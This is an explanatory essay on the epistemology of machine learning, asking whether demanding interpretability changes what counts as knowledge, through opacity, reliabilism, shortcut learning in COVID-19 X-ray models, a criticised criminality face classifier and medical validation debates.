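# Does requiring interpretability change what counts as knowledge from machine learning?

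## What does it mean to require that a model be explainable as well as accurate?

Machine learning builds a computer program from examples instead of hand-written rules. The resulting program, called a model, takes an input such as a chest X-ray and returns an output such as a probability of pneumonia. Hospitals, banks, courts and laboratories use such models, and they usually accept one because it predicts well on cases whose answers they already have. Many scientists, regulators and philosophers also want an account of how the model reaches its outputs, or of why those outputs are right. They disagree about the purpose of this demand. It might set a higher standard for knowledge, or serve a different need, such as a rejected borrower's wish to contest the decision. Present methods might also be unable to meet it.

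### Accuracy, and the dispute over whether it is enough

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning in practice, developers start with a large collection of inputs paired with correct outputs, such as medical scans paired with doctors' diagnoses. A neural network passes each input through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. Training compares the network's outputs with the correct ones and automatically and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, put the typical number of weights in the millions and the largest in the trillions, too many for anyone to follow the adjustments or understand the finished model by inspecting it.

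A good score on the training examples proves little, since a model with many weights can come close to memorising them. Developers therefore measure accuracy on data they set aside before training. But they usually split the data at random, so the held-out cases share any accidental patterns in the training cases. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton gives the example of a set of pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A model may classify everything orange as a basketball and still score highly on held-out pictures. Buijsman and Durán describe a neural network that computed one part of a climate model. It did well on its test set but lost its accuracy once sea-surface temperatures rose by more than 4 kelvin, beyond anything in its training data.

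Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when a model's accuracy score leaves out something they care about. A hiring model, for example, should be lawful and ethical as well as accurate, but nobody knows how to include lawfulness in the error that training reduces.

The dispute over whether predictive success is enough predates today's neural networks. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided users of statistics into two cultures. Those in the data-modelling culture assume that a specified random process produced the data. A medical statistician might assume that the log-odds of death rise linearly with age and blood pressure, estimate the two slopes, and interpret them as facts about the disease. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the natural process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts its results. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, traces the essay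 to the 1990s, when Breiman saw computer scientists largely ignore traditional statistics and often succeed. Breiman thought statisticians' attachment to data models had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions, and that algorithmic models could be more informative as well as more accurate.

Each culture has a valid criticism of the other. When a data model assumes the wrong process, its slopes don't describe nature, while a model that assumes no process may predict well without making nature's workings any clearer. A later response, *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, adds a much smaller third culture, causal modelling. This matters because neither a well-fitting data model nor an accurate predictor is enough to establish what would happen if somebody intervened.

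The same response cites Breiman's estimate that in 2001 the algorithmic culture included 2% of statisticians and many more people in other fields. That culture has grown a good deal since. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning techniques and analysed the 4.9 million papers that mentioned at least one. They labelled the goal of linear and logistic regression, which measure the role of particular variables, as inference, and that of neural networks and similar methods as prediction. Since about 2015 deep learning (neural networks with many layers) has grown faster than scientific output as a whole in all four of their broad domains, while the two regression methods have stagnated or fallen behind. Researchers mostly trained their opaque models themselves until 2021, but after 2022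 many came to rely on commercial language models whose data and weights they cannot inspect.

Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that legitimacy in fields such as medicine now rests increasingly on predictive performance. Their counts support a narrower claim, because a keyword in an abstract shows which tool a team mentioned, not what reviewers accepted as a reason, and researchers can use logistic regression for prediction as easily as for inference. Their field-by-field comparison also shows regression holding steady or growing slightly in the social sciences, business and economics, so the evidence that it is being displaced is stronger for medicine.

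### Opacity

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider detect about 600 million particle collisions a second and keep about 100. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) reports that some of them have called the prospect of using deep learning to sort collisions "a nightmare", because nobody could reconstruct why the system discarded a given collision. She finds the same unease among lawmakers and among doctors, who decline to use diagnostic software that gives no reasons. She reads the European Union's data protection regulation, in effect since May 2018, as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

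What troubles these people is usually called opacity, and the usual definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but Buijsman and Durán apply the definition to machine learning. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies a version of it to language models, because neither users nor engineers can at present survey their steps in real time.

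Opacity in this sense is relative to a person, so a program may be opaque to a doctor but not to its programmer. It also depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys notes that one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to matter, and that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of an instrument must know what happens inside it. The same question arises for models. If a strong record of correct outputs is all that bears on whether to believe the next one, a person who doesn't know the weights is missing nothing relevant, but that ignorance matters if belief needs support from the model's workings. The definition doesn't settle this question, so calling a model opaque does not yet show that anyone lacks knowledge.

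Creel objects to Humphreys's emphasis on the speed of computation. Even trivial calculations run too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand them afterwards from the code and logs. The difficulty comes from a program's size and the interactions between its steps. Checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime, and someone who finished might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result. Creel therefore distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

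Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program computes. Climate modellers lose it when they join many sub-models with local patches that make the program run but have no basis in theory. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map the sky, found coding errors that their field had not noticed when two standard software packages gave different results for the same calculation. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run of the program, on a particular machine with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's electronics, which nobody would discover by reading the algorithm or the code.

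A person can have any of these without the others. For example, an engineer can state a small neural network's training algorithm, read every weight and follow an image through the layers, yet still be unable to say what procedure the trained network uses to tell one kind of image from another. Creel counts this as a failure of functional transparency. She values transparency partly because it makes errors easier to find, though her cosmology example slightly weakens that reason, since comparing outputs revealed the errors before anyone scrutinized the numerical details.

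### What "interpretable" names

One response to opacity is to build an inherently interpretable model, whose structure itself lets a person follow how it reaches an output. For example, a triage model might consist entirely of a rule that a nurse can read: admit patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150, keep other patients overnight if they are over 80 years old, and send everyone else home.

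The alternative is to keep an opaque model and use a separate method after training to explain its behaviour, which is called a post-hoc explanation. For images, a common choice is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a slight change would most alter the model's output, perhaps a patch at the lower left of an X-ray. A saliency map is a feature attribution, meaning that it estimates how much each input feature contributes to an output. Because the map is separate from the model, it can misrepresent what the model does. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Lipton adds that a saliency map is only local, and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

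"Interpretable" covers several properties, even among models that need no separate explanation. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

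In practice, a model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of inputs keeps its algorithmic transparency, but nobody can simulate it, and a very deep decision tree may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Decomposability can also mislead. Lipton points out that the weight connecting vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. People have none of the three properties. They offer post-hoc explanations, and the process they use to explain a decision may differ from the one they used to make it.

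"Interpretability" and "explainability" still have no settled meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by Lipton's three notions and still calls interpretability ill-defined. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) reserve "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for the further step of connecting that structure with what physicists know about nature. By their definitions, explainability always requires some interpretability. Other authors treat the two words as synonyms, so a claim that a model is "explainable" means little unless its author defines the word.

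### Knowledge, justification and understanding

Whether requiring explainability affects what counts as knowledge depends on what knowledge is. On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief, where justification is whatever makes a belief properly held and not a lucky guess. Suppose a doctor believes her patient will recover because a model predicted it, and the patient does recover. Her belief was true, but on this account she knew it only if the belief was also justified.

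Internalists hold that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to the reasons that support it. Externalists hold that facts she has no access to can justify a belief, especially the fact that it came from a process that tends to give true results. Computational reliabilism is an externalist view on which belief in an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone knows how it works.

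The choice between requiring an explanation and accepting accuracy alone corresponds only loosely to the divide between internalism and externalism. An internalist doctor can cite the held-out test results as her reason, since she has access to them even if she has no access to the weights. An externalist may also want an explanation, as evidence that the process stays reliable in conditions the test did not cover, such as the warmer seas in the climate network example.

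Understanding something differs from knowing that it is true. A student can know on a teacher's word that smoking causes cancer and have no idea why. Philosophers distinguish explanatory understanding, a grasp of why something happens, from objectual understanding, a grasp of a whole domain or system, including how its parts connect. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the two are levels of one kind of understanding. He notes that post-hoc explanation seems at first to aim at explanatory understanding of a single output, while objectual understanding requires a grasp of the model's inner workings. But in his view, a person needs some approximate picture of the whole model before an explanation of one output can make sense.

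Páez also discusses the contested idea that understanding, unlike knowledge, can rest partly on falsehoods, as when scientists reason with idealisations they know to be untrue. If so, a simplified account of a model could give understanding without being entirely faithful to the model, though it would still need to be accurate about what its user relies on.

### Three kinds of claim

Machine learning can leave us wanting to understand either the model or the world, and the two are easy to confuse, as a medical case that Lipton takes from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues shows. A model trained to predict the probability of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, presumably because hospitals treated them more aggressively.

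The statement "this patient, who has asthma, is at low risk of dying" is a prediction claim, a claim that a particular output is correct. It may well have been true given the care that asthmatic patients were getting at the time, and the natural way to check it is to look at the outcomes of similar patients.

"The model lowers its estimate when the record mentions asthma" is a model claim, meaning a claim about how the model reaches its outputs. To establish it, someone has to read the model, if its form allows that, or change the asthma entry and observe the output. Following up patients cannot establish it. Neither can high accuracy, because different models can predict almost equally well while using different features. All the models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best form the Rashomon set.

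"Asthma protects people with pneumonia" is a world claim, a claim about how the thing being modelled is structured or caused. This one is presumably false, although the prediction claim and the model claim may both be true. To support a world claim like this, a researcher needs evidence that connects the model with the disease. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

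If a hospital had used the model for triage, Lipton observes, asthmatic patients might have received less aggressive treatment, and the predictions of low risk would no longer have been true. A doctor who knew that the model relied on asthma could have seen the danger, but only if she also knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients. Whether a model needs to be explainable may therefore depend on the kind of claim being made. A hospital that continues to treat asthmatics as before might still get good predictions without an explanation, but a researcher who wants to know how asthma affects pneumonia patients would need more than an accurate explanation of how the model works.

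## Can a model's prediction be known to be true without an explanation?

A hospital can check a model's predictions against what later happens to its patients, even if no one can explain them. But a doctor whose screen shows "pneumonia" has to decide whether to believe it before she knows the outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether she can be justified in believing it without an explanation of how the model reached it.

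### Tracing an output or trusting its source

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets out two definitions of justification. Under the one he ascribes to supporters of transparency, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to think the algorithm did reach it that way. His example is LIME, which fits a simple model to an opaque model's behaviour around a single case. When the opaque model predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

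The core of computational reliabilism, as Durán defines it, is that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if most of its outputs are true, where "true" can mean adequate for the purpose at hand. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, so the algorithm must be one that would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including untried ones. A lucky run of correct answers isn't enough to make it reliable.

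Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, show the appeal of this view with a well-known example. A novice and an expert birdwatcher both correctly believe that a bird they see is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert is justified because she can reliably recognise birds, even though she can't describe the mental processes involved. A well-trained bird classifier resembles the expert in this respect. If she can know what the bird is without explaining how, it is hard to see why a classifier's opacity should stop its user from knowing.

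Definition by tracing has another weakness. If a model predicted flu for every patient whose surname begins with F, anyone could trace and confirm the path to its output, but nobody would be justified in believing the prediction. An accurate model claim supports a prediction claim only when combined with something else, such as medical knowledge that sneezing and headache are signs of flu. Durán similarly objects that it is circular to justify an output by citing the functions that produced it. But few people who ask for explanations would accept the definition he attributes to them. They want to compare the model's grounds with what they already know, and his objection doesn't apply to that use of explanations.

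Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, raise a different difficulty: the program that explains an opaque model is usually another algorithm whose steps the user cannot trace. It may produce a persuasive heat map that omits variables that affected the result. If the user must trace the explainer's steps before believing it, she has the same problem with the explainer as with the model. If she may believe it because its explanations are usually correct, she is still depending on a program's reliability. The difficulty is much smaller for a short rule list, which a person can read without a second program.

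Reliabilism has its own version of this regress. Pure reliabilism requires no evidence that the algorithm is reliable, so it is little help to a hospital choosing software. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that the original statement of computational reliabilism, which Durán wrote with Nico Formanek, also requires people to give explicit reasons for thinking the process reliable. They therefore call the theory a hybrid, because the process's reliability, an external fact, justifies the belief, but a responsible user also needs accessible evidence of that reliability.

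### Evidence that an algorithm is reliable

Durán calls the evidence "reliability indicators" and sorts it into technical performance, scientific practice and social scrutiny. His main positive example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and research papers and picked out baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, as a treatment for COVID-19.

Technical performance includes a method's accuracy, error rates, handling of data, and tolerance of data unlike the training set, as well as its history of successes and failures. BenevolentAI used best-first search, an established way of finding promising paths through a network of connected items. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose inadequately tested software gave patients radiation overdoses.

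Under scientific practice, Durán asks how far the developers have built accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge into the algorithm. BenevolentAI's network linked diseases, genes and drugs through known causal relationships. Durán imagines a second version that proposes a drug from patterns in the data alone. He argues that researchers would not be justified in believing its proposal at face value, but could become justified after relating it to existing knowledge of COVID-19 and testing the drug in clinical trials.

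Social scrutiny covers debate, replication and further testing by the wider community. After the announcement about baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against other viruses, a particular danger for patients with weak immune systems. The team that proposed the drug accepted that the system's output held only under certain conditions, and laboratory work on baricitinib continued.

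Durán doesn't claim that any single indicator guarantees reliability, and he leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict. A hospital may face this conflict when a model has excellent test results but no basis in medical theory. Under Durán's computational reliabilism, users don't have to trace each output, but someone must still know a good deal about the system's design. For example, to judge whether BenevolentAI includes the right causal relationships, someone has to know what its developers built into it. Schmidt and Blatt agree that evidence of reliability reduces the need for transparency without eliminating it.

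### The face classifier

Durán's main example of failure comes from a notorious study by Wu and Zhang (2016), who trained four classifiers to distinguish photographs of criminals from photographs of other people. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, and labelled 730 of them criminal and 1,126 non-criminal. Durán reports that their neural network was right about 95% of the time, but the original paper gives its accuracy as 89.51%.

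Durán's figure of 0.9540 is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The network gives every photograph a score, and AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph from the criminal group scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the other group. It measures how well the scores rank the photographs across all possible cut-offs, whereas accuracy is the share of photographs labelled correctly at one cut-off. The network's error rate was about one in ten, twice what it would be if 0.9540 were its accuracy. A rule that labelled every man in the collection non-criminal would have been 61% accurate.

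Durán also reports that Wu and Zhang modified the network's architecture and found that its accuracy held up, which would have been a useful check. But Wu and Zhang write that they retrained the weights of AlexNet, an existing image classifier, without changing its architecture. As another check, they assigned the two labels at random and trained the classifiers again. Average accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that only a real difference between the two groups could explain their first result.

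This conclusion doesn't follow, because random labelling breaks the connection between the labels and everything about the photographs, including how they were taken. The criminals' photographs were government identity portraits, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents. A network that had learned to tell these two kinds of photograph apart would do well with the true labels and fall to chance with random ones. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) attributes the high accuracies in this line of research to extraneous differences between the two groups of images.

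Wu and Zhang did try to rule out such factors. They cropped away clothing and background, converted the images to greyscale, and added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras. At the highest noise level the network was still 76.88% accurate. But they controlled for only the obvious facial expressions, such as smiles, and had no data on the men's social and economic status. They expected accuracy to fall if they could control for status. Their labels were doubtful too, since 330 of the 730 "criminals" were wanted suspects. They later called treating court convictions as ground truth a serious oversight.

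Durán takes the study to show that accuracy is not sufficient for justification. The network has no connection to any theory of crime, so no one is justified in believing that a man is a criminal because the network labels him one. This verdict is surely right, but it is hard to reconcile with his definition, which requires only that most outputs be true. Theory may matter because models without it tend to fail on new cases, in which case it is one more sign of reliability. But if a model without theory could never justify belief, however well it performed on every kind of case, then justification requires more than reliability, and computational reliabilism is incomplete. The first reading fits better with Durán's remark that clinical trials could vindicate a purely data-driven drug proposal.

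The example is also a poor test of transparency, because Wu and Zhang defended their network with performance scores and did not trace how it reached its outputs. A faithful explanation showing that the network relied on the style of photograph would have counted strongly against them. Durán concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a post-hoc explanation could show that the network ignored scientifically relevant features.

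### Reliable over which cases?

When critics warned of the danger of such a classifier, Wu and Zhang replied with a calculation. They took the crime rate in China to be 0.36%, and assumed that the network would flag 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a man whom the network flags is a criminal:

P(criminal | flagged) = (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044

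In a population of 100,000 men, the network would label about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the 99,640 other men as criminals. More than 95% of its "criminal" labels would be false. Yet about 93% of all its labels would be true, because nearly all the men are not criminals and it would label most of them correctly.

If a process is reliable when most of its outputs are true, the network is reliable over the whole population but very unreliable when it labels someone a criminal. The process behind any belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and the descriptions can have very different success rates. A reliabilist therefore has to say which description determines whether the belief is justified. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

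Consider a medical version. A model classifies the scans of 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 had their scans on a portable machine.

| Patients | Number | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 9,000 | 8,820 | 180 | 98% |
| Portable machine | 1,000 | 680 | 320 | 68% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

A doctor receives an output about a patient from the portable group. If she knows about the portable machine and has seen the separate results, she should be about 68% confident in the output. The overall figure of 95% is correct, but it is no longer relevant to her. Confidence of 68% may be enough to order another test, but it would be odd to say that she knows the diagnosis.

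Now suppose the hospital told her only the overall figure and she doesn't know which machine took the scan. Her evidence supports 95% confidence, so an internalist can say her belief is justified. A reliabilist who counts all the scans as one process will agree. One who treats portable scans as a separate process will say her belief is unjustified, although she has done nothing wrong. Durán's definition is compatible with both verdicts.

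Durán comes closest to an answer when he says that an algorithm may be only locally reliable and refers to an "appropriate range of cases", a phrase he takes from the philosopher William Alston. His example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It had been successful in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that a recommendation is wrong, however, and Durán himself notes reports that IBM exaggerated its claims for the system. Country and hospital are also only two of many ways to divide patients.

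The doctor should not always use the narrowest group to which her patient belongs, because one can keep narrowing until the group contains only that patient, for whom the model is either 100% or 0% accurate. Small groups also give poor estimates. With 1,000 portable scans, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 20 points if there were only 20 scans. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest group that has enough tested cases and some feature, such as blurrier images, that gives reason to expect a different error rate. Sharing the first letter of a surname gives no such reason.

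An explanation can help by suggesting which groups to examine. If the model depends on fine detail in the image, someone should check its results on less detailed scans. But getting the 68% figure still requires comparing the model's outputs with diagnoses. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. If half of them had portable scans, accuracy would fall from 95% to 83% without any change in the model.

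Schmidt and Blatt count the user as part of the process that must be reliable. They describe a robot that helps emergency workers explore dangerous buildings and labels objects on a screen. If it displays "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take the door as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. One operator may therefore form beliefs reliably and the other may not, even though the algorithm's output is the same. They also argue that the share of true beliefs a process must produce to count as reliable should rise with the moral stakes. Sixty-eight per cent might be enough for sorting holiday photographs, but it would be far too low for finding explosives.

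### Could the belief easily have been false?

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a doctor may lack knowledge even with a very high accuracy figure for exactly the right group of patients. In their example, a doctor uses an opaque system to predict a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. He has evidence that the system is reliable, and his belief is true. But such systems can malfunction, he can't check whether this output is correct, and the stakes are high. They conclude that he is lucky to have formed a true belief, and that this kind of luck is incompatible with knowledge.

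Schmidt and colleagues rely on a safety condition, which usually says that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time. Her belief is true, but she doesn't know the time, because if she had looked a minute later she would have formed a false belief in the same way. Schmidt and colleagues propose their own version of the condition, Safety*, and apply it relative to the doctor's perspective. From that perspective his belief could easily be false, even though his evidence indicates that the system works well.

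Much of the argument depends on its reference to the doctor's perspective. If the system is working properly and would continue to do so under slightly different conditions, then his belief could not easily have been false in the usual sense, whether or not the system is opaque. But the doctor can't tell whether the system has malfunctioned, since a wrong risk score looks just like a right one. An externalist can accept all of this and still deny that the doctor's inability to notice a malfunction matters when there isn't one.

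The argument also casts doubt on ordinary medical knowledge. A doctor who reads a potassium level from a blood test can't see whether the laboratory's analyser has malfunctioned, and few doctors could explain its electronics. If she still knows her patient's potassium level, opacity alone doesn't prevent knowledge. Laboratories do regularly test analysers on samples with known values, and an impossible result would stand out. But if these checks are what distinguish the analyser from a model, a hospital could arrange similar checks for the model.

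More validation might not give the doctor knowledge. Someone with one lottery ticket in a million has an excellent reason to expect to lose, but many philosophers deny that, before the draw, she knows she will lose. On this view, raising a system's measured accuracy from 98% to 99.9% would make the doctor's belief more likely to be true without turning it into knowledge, as long as he still couldn't detect a failure in the case before him. The hospital could address that problem more directly by testing the system each morning on scans with known diagnoses, warning the doctor when a patient differs from those in the training data, or getting a second opinion from a test that fails for different reasons.

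An explanation could serve the same purpose. *Critical Engagement* argues that transparency lets doctors treat a model somewhat as they would a colleague, by assessing the reasons for its judgement and revising their own. For example, a doctor could see that a risk score depended on an obviously wrong entry in the patient's record, which an overall accuracy figure could not reveal. For this to make her belief safer, the explanation has to be faithful and she has to be able to recognise a bad reason. If plausible explanations accompanied right and wrong outputs alike, they would not help her tell which were wrong. Experiments are needed to establish whether explanations do help doctors catch errors.

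If the doctor would have knowledge in a low-stakes case with the same system and evidence, the high stakes in the example explain part of the result that Schmidt and colleagues attribute to opacity. Their argument is most convincing as a claim about what a doctor needs before he acts on a single output he cannot check. It gives less support to the general claim that nobody can gain knowledge from an opaque model.

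### Shortcuts in COVID-19 scans

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated such models. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one source and those of other patients from another, so any visible difference between the sources could help predict the label. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the available data but has no suitable connection with the disease.

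The models did well on held-out images from the original sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers also applied explanation methods, which suggested that accuracy fell because the models were relying partly on features outside the lungs, such as lettering near the edge of an image.

A doctor at one of those other hospitals would have had sufficient reason not to believe the model's outputs from the test result alone, without knowing about the lettering. But DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing elsewhere can miss a shortcut, because the new hospital's images may share it. The model would then pass the test but might fail at a third hospital, or at the second after staff changed how they mark X-rays. Their explanations revealed this risk, which an accuracy score from the second hospital would not have done. They concluded that developers should use explanation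 methods before deploying any model clinically.

That conclusion is stronger than the case requires. Anyone who knew where the images came from could have suspected a shortcut before running either test, as critics did when they asked where Wu and Zhang got their photographs. Explanation methods are one way to discover that a test set is unrepresentative. How dependably they find shortcuts nobody already suspects is a separate question.

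Smart and colleagues give an example from nature of the same failure. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light more strongly than water, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and become stuck. Their method works well where there are no pools of oil, and no amount of testing there would reveal the weakness.

### Explanation and validation in medicine

In medicine, the dispute is over when a clinician is justified in using an opaque AI system's output. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two positions. On the Explanation View, the clinician is justified only if she has a post-hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced the output. On the Validation View, the clinician is justified if the system has passed the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs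 and medical devices. Using a system that has passed these standards but offers no explanation is therefore justified on the Validation View but not on the Explanation View.

Supporters of the Validation View, including the philosopher Alex London, reply that doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism remains unknown after decades of research, because randomised trials have shown that they work. They argue that it would be inconsistent to accept these drugs but reject an equally well-tested model merely because it is opaque.

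London's argument refutes the view that medical knowledge always requires an explanation. It applies less well to most existing models, because it depends on the word "equally". A randomised trial compares what happens to patients who receive a treatment with what happens to patients who don't, whereas a score on stored X-rays shows only how often a model's outputs match the labels. A model with only a good test score would also fail the stricter form of the Validation View that Holm quotes, which requires testing on many different populations and evidence that patients' health actually improves.

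A drug's chemical composition stays the same from year to year, but developers may retrain a model as its patients and equipment change. A doctor who has learned when to trust one version may not know how the next one differs. Neither an explanation of a single output nor a trial of the earlier version would tell her. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this problem "update opacity" and argues that existing solutions to the black-box problem are poorly suited to it. He considers other remedies, such as explanations that compare versions and updates designed to remain compatible with what users have learned, but finds limitations in each.

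Clinicians' wishes are less clear than either side tends to assume. Holm cites research in which clinicians said they needed explanations to justify decisions based on AI. *The Black Box and the Physician*, which draws on interviews and evaluation forms about systems for cancer and multiple sclerosis, finds medical professionals far more concerned with training data and validation than with a system's internal logic. Both findings concern what would make doctors comfortable, so they do not show what would make doctors' beliefs true.

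Holm defends the Explanation View, but he concedes that adequate validation can give a clinician good reason to think an output is correct. He instead bases his case for explanation on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient discuss the evidence and choose a treatment together. He borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. An opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why this treatment is likely to work better than the alternatives.

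The woman deserves a better answer, but an account of how the model ranked the treatments may not provide it. She may want to know how her cancer could spread, which requires a claim about the disease itself, or how her chances of survival compare under each treatment, which requires further predictions. A list of the inputs that raised the model's score would answer neither question, even if it were perfectly faithful to the model.

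### Deferring to a model

Bjerring and Busch argue that once AI systems surpass medical practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, practitioners will have a prima facie obligation (one that other considerations can outweigh) to align their verdicts with those of the systems. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that some such systems very plausibly already serve as epistemic authorities, as a doctor does for a patient who accepts her diagnosis. Some theories require an authority to have beliefs of its own, which would seem to exclude AI systems, and the paper treats that exclusion as a reason to doubt those theories.

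Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the usual justifications for trusting scientific instruments and experts don't transfer to deep neural networks, though networks resemble both in some ways. We rely on an instrument largely because people understand how it works, and on an expert largely because of her standing among people who can question and correct her. If neither justification applies to networks, that would explain why analogies with drugs, birdwatchers and blood analysers are of limited use. A network's test results could still be evidence, and Duede does not deny that scientists can be justified in relying on a network.

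Even where deference is reasonable, a doctor may know something that the model doesn't use. Suppose that in the example of the 10,000 scans, she would diagnose 85% of patients correctly in either group. The model is more accurate overall, and if she always accepts its output, 9,500 patients will be diagnosed correctly. If she accepts it for typical patients but uses her own judgement for those with portable scans, the number rises to 9,670. She doesn't need to know how the model works to do this, but she does need to know its accuracy for each group.

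### Epistemic and moral justification

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify belief in an opaque model's output, and they suggest that calls for explainability may be misplaced if their purpose is to repair a gap in knowledge. But they think reliability is not enough when a model's use has serious consequences for people. Its users then also need moral justification, meaning a reason why acting on its outputs is permissible.

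A person can be justified in believing a prediction without being justified in acting on it. A judge might have strong evidence that a model predicts reoffending accurately for defendants like the one before her. She could be justified in believing that he will probably reoffend and still be wrong to imprison him for a crime he hasn't committed. Improving the model's accuracy wouldn't remove that objection. Smart and colleagues propose that people surround a model with a moral "wrapper" of robust human procedures and keep checking that the model still fits the population it serves.

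Durán and Jongsma draw a similar line in medicine. A doctor needs a justified belief that a treatment is likely to help before she may give it, but that belief isn't enough to justify giving it, because she also has to consider the patient's wishes and her own responsibility. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* goes further, arguing that proper care includes being able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation, out of respect for the patient's dignity and autonomy. On this view, a doctor would compromise her care for the patient if she relied on an accurate black box without understanding the reasons for its output, even if her diagnosis was correct.

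If Schmidt and Blatt are right that higher moral stakes raise the standard for calling a process reliable, then moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. They do so by requiring a lower error rate, which more testing might achieve. But a patient who asks for reasons because the decision concerns her own body would not get them from a lower error rate.

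## Must scientists understand a model to understand the world with it?

A network that predicts which patients will develop schizophrenia may be accurate enough for a hospital to use. But a psychiatrist who studies the disease wants to know why those patients develop it, which calls for a world claim. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the psychiatrist can get one even from a network that nobody understands. In Sullivan's view, the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a neural network is a lack of evidence connecting the two, not the network's opacity.

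### Coins on a checkerboard

Sullivan begins with a model that is easy to follow. In 1971 Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many human populations are segregated. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved the coin to the nearest empty square, and he continued until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay where most of its neighbours were of the other kind.

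The coins stand for people of different races and the empty squares for vacant houses. The model shows that individual preferences could segregate a city without any institutional racism. This is a how-possibly explanation, which describes what could produce a phenomenon. A how-actually explanation describes what does produce it, and here that requires evidence from outside the model that such preferences drive real people's moves. Sullivan reports that researchers produced some limited evidence of this about twenty years later. If they had found instead that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would have worked the same way but would not have explained segregation in any actual city.

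Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents "link uncertainty". Schelling's model had a lot of it in 1971, although everyone could see how the model worked.

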